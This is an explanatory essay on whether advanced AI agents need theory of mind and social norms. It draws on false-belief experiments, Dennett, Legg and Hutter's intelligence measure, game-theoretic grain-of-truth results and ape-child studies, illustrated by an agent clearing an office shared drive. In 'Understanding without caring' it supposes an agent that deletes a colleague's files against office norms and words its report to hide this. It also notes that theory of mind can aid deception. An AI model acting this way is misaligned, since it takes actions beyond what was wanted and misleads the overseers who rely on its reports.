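# Do advanced AI agents need to understand other minds and social norms?

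## What it means to understand other minds and norms

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists soon adopted it to study children. AI researchers now use it too, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions) increasingly work among people. They disagree about whether such agents need a theory of mind or a grasp of social norms. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and the rest arises because people use "understand" and "need" to mean different things.

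Suppose the office manager of a design firm tells an AI agent to "free up space on the shared drive". The drive is 96 per cent full and forty people keep files on it. Priya, a designer, is on leave, and her largest folder holds video renders that nobody has opened for eighteen months. The manager is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The agent can go wrong in at least five ways, each because it lacks a different ability.

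### Five abilities

The simplest ability is predicting behaviour from regularities. The video team uploads about 200 gigabytes to the drive every Monday morning, and an agent can learn this from the logs and use it without knowing why the team does it. An agent that cannot find such patterns would clear 50 gigabytes on Friday and report success, and the drive would be full again by ten o'clock on Monday.

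A person's past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do when they act on a belief that has just become false. Predicting their action means attributing that belief to them, and psychologists have a standard test of whether a child can do this. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. The child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and while she is away Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, where Sally still believes it is. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, check that the child has followed and remembered the story.

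All 61 children in the study answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally's belief, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times, all by pointing to where the marble really was. The task is designed to reveal this error. If Sally's belief were true, a child could predict where she would look just by knowing where the marble was, so only a false belief shows whether the child is keeping track of what she believes.

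A child might still fail because the puzzle is hard, not because it involves a mind. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for this that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a photograph before the object moves, and the child has to predict where the object will be in the picture. This task is about as difficult, but it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

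Suppose the agent moves Priya's renders from the shared drive to an archive server and leaves no note, because it doesn't represent what she believes. Like Sally, Priya still expects to find them where she left them. When she finds the old folder empty, she concludes that the files are gone and spends two days making them again.

Passing the test would not guarantee that an agent avoids this. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) distinguishes prompted theory of mind, which an explicit cue sets off, from the spontaneous kind. The experimenter's question is a cue that Sally's point of view matters, whereas nobody in the office asks the agent where Priya will look. The paper adds that researchers increasingly doubt the old conclusion about autism, partly because it rests on prompted tests. The 1985 study hinted at the same gap, since the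 four autistic children who passed still had marked social difficulties. Baron-Cohen and colleagues noted that social competence must depend on many other things.

Beliefs can also be about other people's beliefs. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) illustrates this second-order case with a story. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer and goes out of the room. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, not noticing that Murat is watching through the window. She therefore thinks he will look in the drawer, although he knows the chocolate is in the toy box. Children can answer questions about what Ayla thinks Murat believes one to three years later than questions about what one person believes. In a modified version, the mother then moves the chocolate to the TV stand, so a child who reports where it really is says "the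 TV stand", while a child who reports Murat's belief says "the toy box". Among 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17 per cent of the answers were right, and 65 per cent of the wrong answers gave Murat's own belief.

Office work depends on second-order beliefs. Suppose the agent does tell the manager about the archive, and the manager assumes that Priya got the same message. To notice that nobody will now warn Priya, the agent has to represent what the manager believes about what Priya believes.

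Agents also need to interpret instructions. This ability is often called intent inference, and it means working out what a person wants from incomplete instructions, behaviour and context. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) observed that people often cannot say what they want without being more specific than they mean to be. In his example, a diner orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, a detail the diner may not care about. Similarly, a manager who asks an agent to free up space on the shared drive may be just as happy with a bigger drive, if what she wants is for Monday's upload to go through. She also leaves out what she considers obvious, such as the need to keep signed client contracts. An agent without intent inference would start by deleting the largest files, including those contracts, because she didn't exclude them.

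This ability draws on theory of mind. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) summarises the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker means something by intending the hearer to recognise that intention. The Sally-Anne test does not measure this ability, since an agent could be right about where everyone thinks every file is and still misread the request. Children also develop the two abilities at different times. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, a review, describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 18 months pointed out or fetched a marker that an adult had dropped and was searching for. Most children cannot answer the question about Sally until years later.

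A norm is a standard, shared in a group, that classes behaviour as acceptable or not, and the group upholds it by responding to violations. A response that leaves the violator worse off is a sanction, which can be anything from silence or disapproval to exclusion or punishment. At the design firm, nobody deletes a colleague's files without asking, not even obvious junk. An agent that has the other abilities but does not know this might correctly infer that the manager wants space and that Priya has no further use for the renders, and delete them. Priya would lose nothing of value, but she would still be angry, and her colleagues would take her side. Better inference about the manager's wishes would not have helped, because the standard belongs to the group. The manager may never have thought about it, and might break it herself.

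An agent that knows one office's norms may not be able to learn another's. Suppose it moves to the firm's second branch, where by unwritten custom nobody deletes files, even duplicates, from a folder with a colleague's name on it. The agent deletes some duplicates from these folders. Colleagues start replying curtly to its messages, and two of them withdraw its access to their folders. To learn from these reactions, the agent has to recognize them as sanctions, work out that they were caused by the deletions and not, say, by the time it sent its messages, and then change what it does. An agent without that ability would log the lost access as a technical fault, ask for it back and delete more duplicates the following week. Some researchers call this ability normative competence and consider it central to alignment.

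### Understanding without caring

An agent could have all five abilities and use them against Priya. It knows that she is away until the twentieth and believes her files are safe, that the manager looks only at the percentage figure, and that the office would object to a deletion. It uses this knowledge to delete the renders and word its report so that nobody asks about them. Ward argues more generally that a better theory of mind may help AI systems cooperate with people, but may equally help them deceive and manipulate. Deception is the intention to cause a false belief, which requires some grasp of what a belief is.

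An agent cares about people or norms, as the term is used here, if it gives weight to people's interests or to what the norms require when it chooses. This does not require feelings. An agent can also care without understanding. If it gives great weight to Priya's interests but cannot tell what she believes, it will still leave her with an empty folder.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

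Now suppose that the agent does write to Priya before she returns. Does it understand her, or does it merely predict her?

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the main reason this is hard to answer from the outside. It distinguishes three stances for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material state and the laws of nature, as when predicting that a branch will break when the snow comes. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett's example was a chess computer. Even its designers could no longer predict its moves by tracing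 the program, but an opponent could do fairly well by asking which move was best. Dennett's definition does not imply that such a machine really has beliefs, and the predictions are the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or its store of information.

Ten years later Dennett made the stronger claim that being a believer, in the fullest sense, is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. He had to exclude the lectern in front of him. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and this fits its behaviour but predicts nothing we didn't already know.

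In the shared drive example, "the agent believes that Priya thinks the renders are in the old folder" may be the best available prediction of what the agent does. But the stance doesn't show how the agent comes to message Priya. The agent could use a detailed model of what she knows or a one-line rule: when a file moves, notify its owner. Researchers who study animal behaviour call this Povinelli's problem, after the psychologist Daniel Povinelli. He and his colleagues, quoted in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, held that an animal can produce exactly the same behaviour with or without explicitly representing mental states. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* notes that the argument could in principle extend to people when they give no verbal evidence of thinking about minds. The problem also applies to the Sally-Anne test. Arslan and colleagues cite a rule-based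 computer model which suggests that a child could pass by linking people to alternative states of affairs, without explicitly reasoning about beliefs.

Behaviour can still be evidence of understanding if the situations vary enough. The one-line rule fails if the owner has left the firm, or if Priya asked for the move herself, and each exception needs another rule. A model of what Priya knows covers all of them. The underlying reason, according to *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, is that an intelligent agent can reach one goal by endlessly many routes, so tracking the goal is simpler than tracking the routes. The longer an agent keeps succeeding in unfamiliar situations, the less likely it is to be relying on a list of rules, though no single test can show this.

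### Four senses of "need"

The claim that an agent needs to understand people can mean that without this understanding it could not be generally intelligent, that it would fail at tasks among people, that it could not be aligned, or that it would not count as an agent with beliefs. Alignment is the fit between an AI system's aims and conduct and what people want and value. Writers disagree about whether the standard is set by the principal's wishes or by those of everyone the system affects.

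The mishaps on the shared drive are evidence about work among people, but they are little evidence about intelligence in general, since a system that proves theorems may never have to deal with people. Dennett discusses an extreme case in which Martians predict every human movement from physics alone and don't need to take the intentional stance towards us. But if the Martians communicate and learn from one another, Dennett argues, they must treat each other as having beliefs and desires, so they must have those concepts. Whether intelligence in general requires a theory of mind may therefore depend on whether communication counts as part of intelligence.

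Success and alignment can each occur without the other. If the manager judges the work by the percentage of free space, an agent that doesn't know the office's norms can succeed completely and still do what the office rejects. A script that deletes only temporary files older than thirty days, and keeps copies of them, does nothing that anyone has reason to object to, although it understands nobody and could not handle most of what an office wants from an assistant. Even where alignment does require understanding, understanding may not be enough, as the agent with the carefully worded report shows.

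As for beliefs, Dennett's chess computer counts as an intentional system whether or not it represents its opponent's mind. Ward also separates agency from theory of mind. He ties agency to pursuing coherent goals robustly across a range of environments, and requires both agency and theory of mind only for personhood. A philosopher could insist that nothing has beliefs unless it can attribute them to others, but that claim about what belief is would leave open whether the agent can clear a drive.

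### Five positions

Some people argue that an agent could become extremely capable without understanding people at all. Their opponents argue that general intelligence depends on social life and on the culture that groups build up over generations. Some people concerned with alignment argue that an agent must infer what people intend, because no instruction spells it out in full. Others in this group argue that it must be able to learn the norms of whatever community it acts in. Some researchers recommend building advanced systems that do not model people, because they think such systems would be less able to deceive or manipulate anyone.

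## The view that high capability needs no social understanding

Some people think an agent could have general intelligence without a theory of mind or any grasp of social norms. They see working out what a colleague believes as a skill like forecasting the weather, which some jobs require and others don't. The most rigorous support for this view comes from a mathematical definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to other people.

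### Intelligence as reward across environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that most describe an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they described an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but an agent that learns would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

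An agent's intelligence is then its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that uses the history so far to assign probabilities to the next action. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

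K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a random string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

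The sum favours agents that earn reward in many settings, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else, would score very low. A crude program that records which action earned reward after each observation would score higher.

Legg and Hutter's formula includes no particular ability. They treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open which of them an agent uses. When they discuss a psychologist's definition that refers to culture, they remark that culture is part of the agent's environment. The same applies to other minds. In the shared drive example, μ would include the disk, the Monday upload, the manager and Priya, all simply as sources of observations and rewards. If the agent writes to Priya about her renders, it gets the same score for the message whether it modelled her beliefs or followed a one-line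 rule.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's. It starts with every environment in E as a hypothesis and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it well. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and the planning would be infeasible anyway. But Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI approaches optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. AIXI has no built-in idea of a person. If people affect its reward, it learns about them the same way it learns about gravity, by giving more weight to the hypotheses that predict well.

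How much Legg and Hutter's measure supports the view depends on how it weights environments. It gives less weight to environments that take more bits to describe, and an office takes far more than a coin game, so an agent that is hopeless in offices loses very little of its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Weighting environments by how much people want AI to work in them would make social ability a large part of intelligence, because offices and hospitals would count heavily. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for very intelligent machines. Their measure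 shows that one can define general intelligence coherently without mentioning social understanding, but not that anyone could build a generally intelligent agent that lacked it.

### What the orthogonality thesis adds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis differs from this view, though the two are easy to confuse. Bostrom proposed in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under his thesis, an agent could be brilliant at all of these and want only to make paperclips.

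Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to value what people value. If "social understanding" includes giving weight to other people's interests, the thesis implies that high capability does not require it. But the thesis is about goals, and it implies nothing about what an agent needs to know. A paperclip-making AI that could not predict the behavior of its suppliers or regulators would be less intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which includes skill at prediction. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six tasks at which an advanced system might excel, alongside hacking and technology research, and he expected a superintelligence to be able to acquire social skill.

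### Learning without human examples

The best practical example for the view is AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017. It was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. AlphaZero started with a randomly set neural network and played against itself, choosing each move by searching through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to predict which moves the search had rated highly and who had won. As the network improved, the search found better moves, which the network then learned from. AlphaZero beat a leading program in each of the three games.

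AlphaZero did this without modeling what any particular opponent believed. Its search simulates an opponent who chooses moves much as AlphaZero would. That works in chess because both players see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss. A move that works against the best reply works at least as well against any other, so it remains a good move even if the opponent has misunderstood the position.

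Few social situations are purely competitive or purely cooperative. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that the most impressive results from training several agents together come from games of these two kinds. They consider learning unsolved in mixed-motive settings, where interests conflict only in part, such as economic and climate negotiations. Agents that have learned only by playing against themselves can also do badly with a human partner.

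The AI systems that have done well in mathematics first learned from human writing, although mathematics seems a better place to repeat AlphaZero's success because a proof is valid whoever reads it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, the system most like AlphaZero, searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step, and learns from the proofs it finds. But DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then on human-written proofs, and produced most of the practice problems by translating human ones into Lean. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had also learned from human text first, reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The leading models in mathematics in 2026 are also general-purpose language models. Meulemans and colleagues describe the common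 recipe as large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards.

This doesn't show that mathematics requires social understanding. The models may have learned definitions and proof techniques from the text, and what they also learned about people may have been useless for proofs. But the view still lacks an example of a broadly capable system that learned nothing from people, since AlphaZero's great skill is in games with fixed rules. Those who think that general intelligence depends on human culture would say that this dependence explains the lack of an example.

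### Social knowledge as a means

It follows from Legg and Hutter's formula, however, that where people affect an agent's reward, an agent that can predict them will usually get more reward than one that can't. Legg and Hutter make the same point about planning and learning from experience, since an agent that lacked either would succeed in a narrower range of environments. An agent that keeps clearing shared drives would therefore learn that people complain when their files disappear, just as it would learn how the disk stores them. On this account, a capable agent needs only a general ability to learn, and it will pick up social knowledge wherever that knowledge increases its reward.

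This assumes that a general learner can learn about other agents the way it learns about disks. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability between them as evidence comes in, so it can learn about other agents only if the truth about them is in the set. Meulemans and colleagues restate a classic theorem that if the agent initially gives the true environment some positive probability, however small, its predictions converge to the truth. If that probability starts at zero, no evidence will raise it.

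In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this small positive probability a "grain of truth". They studied players who know the rules of a game and repeat it forever. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The grain of truth is hard to secure when the other player is just as powerful. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Simpler agents have the same problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two equally powerful agents can't both meet that requirement when each is part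 of the other's environment.

### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies illustrates the difficulty. In every round, two agents each show a coin with heads or tails up. One agent, the matcher, wins a point if the coins are the same, and the other, the spoiler, wins a point if they differ.

Suppose the matcher thinks the spoiler will show heads with probability p. Showing heads then earns the matcher p points on average, and showing tails earns 1 − p, so it should show heads if p is more than one half and tails if p is less. The spoiler makes the opposite calculation about the matcher. Unless one of them estimates the probability at exactly one half, neither has a reason to randomise, and each follows a fixed rule that determines its move from the rounds so far.

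If either agent's hypotheses include the other's rule, it will eventually predict the other's moves. The matcher would use those predictions to match the spoiler, and the spoiler would use them to avoid matching. Both can't succeed in the same round, so at least one agent must have left the other's real strategy out of its hypotheses.

Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain for games in general. Once the matcher adds the spoiler's rule, its predictions and best strategy change, and the spoiler's hypotheses may not include the new strategy. If the spoiler adds it, its own play changes and the matcher's hypotheses are out of date again. The two agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of agents who use that same set.

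The game has an equilibrium in which both agents randomly show heads half the time. Each then expects to win half the rounds whatever it does, so neither loses by randomising. But a Bayesian agent will randomise only if it expects exactly the same reward from both options. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recount an argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that if a tiny random amount is added to each reward, the chance of an exact tie is zero, and the agents never learn to predict each other.

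### Agents that can model their equals

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs and about themselves. Each query is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

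Allowing the oracle to answer at random when the two outputs are equally likely avoids a contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output whichever the answer implies is less likely. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Matching pennies has the same structure. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make their two options exactly equal, and that Foster and Young's argument fails here because the construction does not allow arbitrary changes to the rewards.

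The hypotheses in this solution are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. They include every computable strategy and the best strategy of a Bayesian agent that uses these same hypotheses, so two equally powerful agents can each take the other into account.

This is still not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the spoiler always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, though it could win all of them by always showing heads. The spoiler could also win every round, by showing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. Neither finds this out, because each began with a strong belief that any departure from its habit would bring zero reward forever, and so never tries anything else. Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent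 picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. This makes it explore enough that it almost certainly ends up playing close to its best response.

The 2016 proof concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which purely Bayesian players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues' 2025 paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, solves that problem. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds come to show each side about half the time. A computer can approximate the strategies to any desired accuracy, but nobody can tell in general how long that will take.

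The theory's weak point is that all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. They speculate in passing that it might be reasonable for "members of a common culture". If so, the theory would assume some of the shared background that critics of the view consider essential to intelligence.

Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, change the agent itself so that it predicts its own actions along with everything else. AIXI, by contrast, treats its own decisions as separate from the world it predicts. They make this change because an agent can predict others accurately only if it accounts for the beliefs they are forming about it. The change matters when two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would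 be better off if both cooperated. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect. An agent that predicts itself as part of the world can cooperate, because it can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose.

They prove that idealised agents of this kind can predict each other consistently, and they call the result "infinite-order theory of mind". The name fits in that the predictions stay consistent however many layers of "I expect that you expect" one adds. But the proof doesn't establish that the agents have a concept of belief, because it is about how well they predict and not how they represent what they predict. Povinelli's problem therefore applies to them as well.

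### How far the formal case reaches

The formal argument holds when an agent's success does not depend on other agents, as in proving theorems. It also holds to some extent in pure competition. An agent that plays matching pennies by tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent without knowing what the opponent is thinking, but it gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. If people are simple enough for an agent to include among its hypotheses, it can in principle learn about them as it learns about everything else.

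The case for this view is weakest when agents are equally capable and their interests partly overlap. No strategy like the coin toss works in general for these agents, since doing well can depend on reaching an arrangement with the other side. A general ability to learn is also not enough if an agent's hypotheses leave out minds like its own, because more data will not add them. Both known solutions address this in the design of the agents, before learning starts. These results are about ideal reasoners, and a real system might get by with a rough model of its rivals, as people do. An agent without even a rough model could still score well on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it would be at a disadvantage when negotiating with an equally capable agent.

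## The view that general intelligence depends on social life and culture

Many psychologists and anthropologists think that human intelligence comes from living among other people and learning what they know, and some AI researchers expect the same to hold for machines. One argument for this view is empirical. It concerns how humans became intelligent, so experiments on children and apes can support or undermine it. The other is a philosophical argument about what a belief is, and its central claim is that nothing could have a thought without another mind to communicate with. A person can accept either argument and reject the other.

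### Children and apes on the same tests

Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue in *The Gap is Social* that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like an ape. The child would have the human ability to absorb a culture but no culture to absorb.

Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can test a related prediction about small children. Children should do better than apes at everything if humans simply have more powerful brains, but at first only on social tasks if humans mainly inherit a talent for learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in close contact with people.

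Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward after it changed places, picking the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just seen, find a reward from someone's gestures, follow a person's gaze, and work out what someone was trying and failing to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

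| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and far better on social ones, as the cultural explanation predicts. But much of their lead comes from the social learning scale, which had only three trials. *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes one task in which an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children followed the example, whereas the apes tried to bite and break the tube. Without the social learning scale, the children's social average would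 be about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees' about 49. The theory-of-mind scale covered only gaze and intentions, so the study doesn't compare the species on false beliefs.

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, the primatologist Frans de Waal, with Boesch and Horner (2008), called the comparison unfair because a human gave the cues in the social tasks, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone. Herrmann and colleagues replied that they had chosen, where possible, tasks on which apes do about as well with a human partner as with another ape, and that the children had been shyer with the experimenters than the apes were. They added that apes learn from others but often prefer to solve a problem their own way. The social learning score may therefore reflect what apes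 choose to copy more than what they are able to learn.

Herrmann and colleagues also raised the possibility that what distinguishes humans is a general grasp of unseen causes, with mental states as one example. The children beat the chimpanzees at some physical tasks that involved a hidden cause, such as working out from a noise where a reward was (85 per cent against 61). This possibility would favour the opposing view that a good general learner learns to understand other minds along with everything else. Herrmann and colleagues think it plausible that humans first evolved this grasp of causes to understand one another, but one cannot tell from their data whether the social use came first.

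### Sharing a goal

Apes understand more about other minds than psychologists used to think, so *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) argued that understanding intentions could not by itself explain human culture. It proposed that humans also have shared intentionality, which *Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) describes as collaboration in which the participants share psychological states, such as a goal and a plan for reaching it. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs share a goal because each is committed to it and knows that the other is too, while two people running for the same bus have the same goal without sharing it.

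When an adult points to a bucket during a game of finding hidden objects, 14-month-old infants infer that the object is in the bucket. Apes look at the bucket but don't infer that it holds the food. They do infer this when a human who has been competing with them tries and fails to reach the bucket. Tomasello and Carpenter think that apes understand a rival's wish to get the food, but not that someone might point to help them.

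Tomasello and Moll describe another experiment, in which an adult suddenly stopped taking part in a joint activity. Every child, at 18 or 24 months, tried at least once to get the adult to start again. No chimpanzee did, even when food was at stake. The experiment included only three chimpanzees, all young and raised by humans, so it is weak evidence about the species.

If Tomasello is right about humans, theory of mind is only part of what made them intelligent. An AI agent that inferred everyone's intentions but used that knowledge only for its own ends would resemble the chimpanzees in his studies more than the children.

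### What no individual could work out

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success as a species more to cumulative culture than to individual brainpower. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats his example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and that people make edible by leaching and toasting it at length. A cook who skipped some steps might notice nothing wrong, because cyanide can do serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who dropped every step that seemed pointless would therefore be worse off than one who copied her elders.

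Experiments support part of Henrich's argument. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and learning programs build virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, but the human participants' reasoning ability also mattered a great deal. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 14 years of contests in which programmers could copy each other's entries. Small changes to the current best entry accounted for 16 times as many successes as big innovations. The entries also became more alike as programmers focused on refining what already worked.

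These results show that groups achieve more than individuals, but not that individual intelligence is a product of culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, uses mathematical models and simulations to explore how culture could have shaped human intelligence. A larger brain has drawbacks, but it can store more of what others know, so its benefits are more likely to outweigh the drawbacks as a group accumulates knowledge. The models show that culture could have driven the growth of the human brain, but testing whether it did requires evidence from fossils and comparisons between species.

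Henrich's argument requires less understanding of other minds than Tomasello's. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, solutions can accumulate through selective copying even when nobody knows why they work. A population of programs that copied each other's best solutions and made small changes to them would have a simple cumulative culture, even if no program represented what another believed.

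### Davidson: no belief without a second speaker

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that any thinker, whatever its biology, needs other minds. In his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", he imagines believing he has a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. Davidson thinks he can be surprised by this only if he notices that what he believed differs from how things are.

Davidson's argument starts from the claim that all thought depends on belief. Someone who hopes for rain, for example, must have some beliefs about what rain is. He then claims that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false. Finally, he argues that a creature gets this idea of error by communicating. When two speakers understand each other, they take themselves to be talking about the same world, which either of them could be wrong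 about.

Davidson later added an argument that interaction with another creature helps determine what a thought is about. Suppose a lone creature reacts whenever it sees a table. The table causes the reaction, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern on the creature's retina, and nothing settles which of these the creature is responding to. If a second creature reacts to the same table, and each notices the other's reactions, the table is where the two causal chains meet. Davidson called this triangulation. The second creature also makes error possible, because its reactions can differ from the first's.

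The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the one from error to communication. He admitted in 1982 that he did not know how to show that communication is the only source of the idea of error, though he could not think of another. Many philosophers also reject the claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Dennett's account of belief, for example, does not require it.

### Wittgenstein: following a rule alone

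In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who learns to add two repeatedly. He writes the series correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. All his earlier examples fit both the teacher's rule and the rule of adding two up to 1,000 and four after that.

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known reading of Wittgenstein on which following a rule depends on a community. He argued that nothing about a person considered alone, including their past answers and anything in their mind, determines which rule they are following. If whatever seems right to a person is right, they cannot make a mistake, and then they are not following a rule. Kripke's solution is that a community supplies the standard. People say that someone is adding if that person's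 answers generally agree with their own, and they correct the person when the answers differ.

Other philosophers object that a community has given only finitely many answers, so the same doubt arises about which rule the whole community is following. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker also disputed Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. They thought that following a rule requires a regular practice, which one person could have. Even Kripke did not rule out someone like Robinson Crusoe following rules alone on his island, but he thought that when we call Crusoe a rule-follower, we apply our own community's standards to him. On Kripke's reading, then, an agent could follow rules without companions, but judging its answers right or wrong depends on some community's standards.

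### Infants, apes and a solitary machine

Infants are a problem for Davidson's view that belief requires language. Tomasello and Carpenter report that by their first birthday, infants point to tell people things those people don't know, even when the infants gain nothing by it. This suggests that infants already have some idea that what a person knows can differ from how things are. Davidson accepted that children go through stages between mindlessness and full thought, and said that we lack a good vocabulary for describing those stages. If gestures count as communication, infants fit a weaker version of his argument, because they communicate well before they can form sentences.

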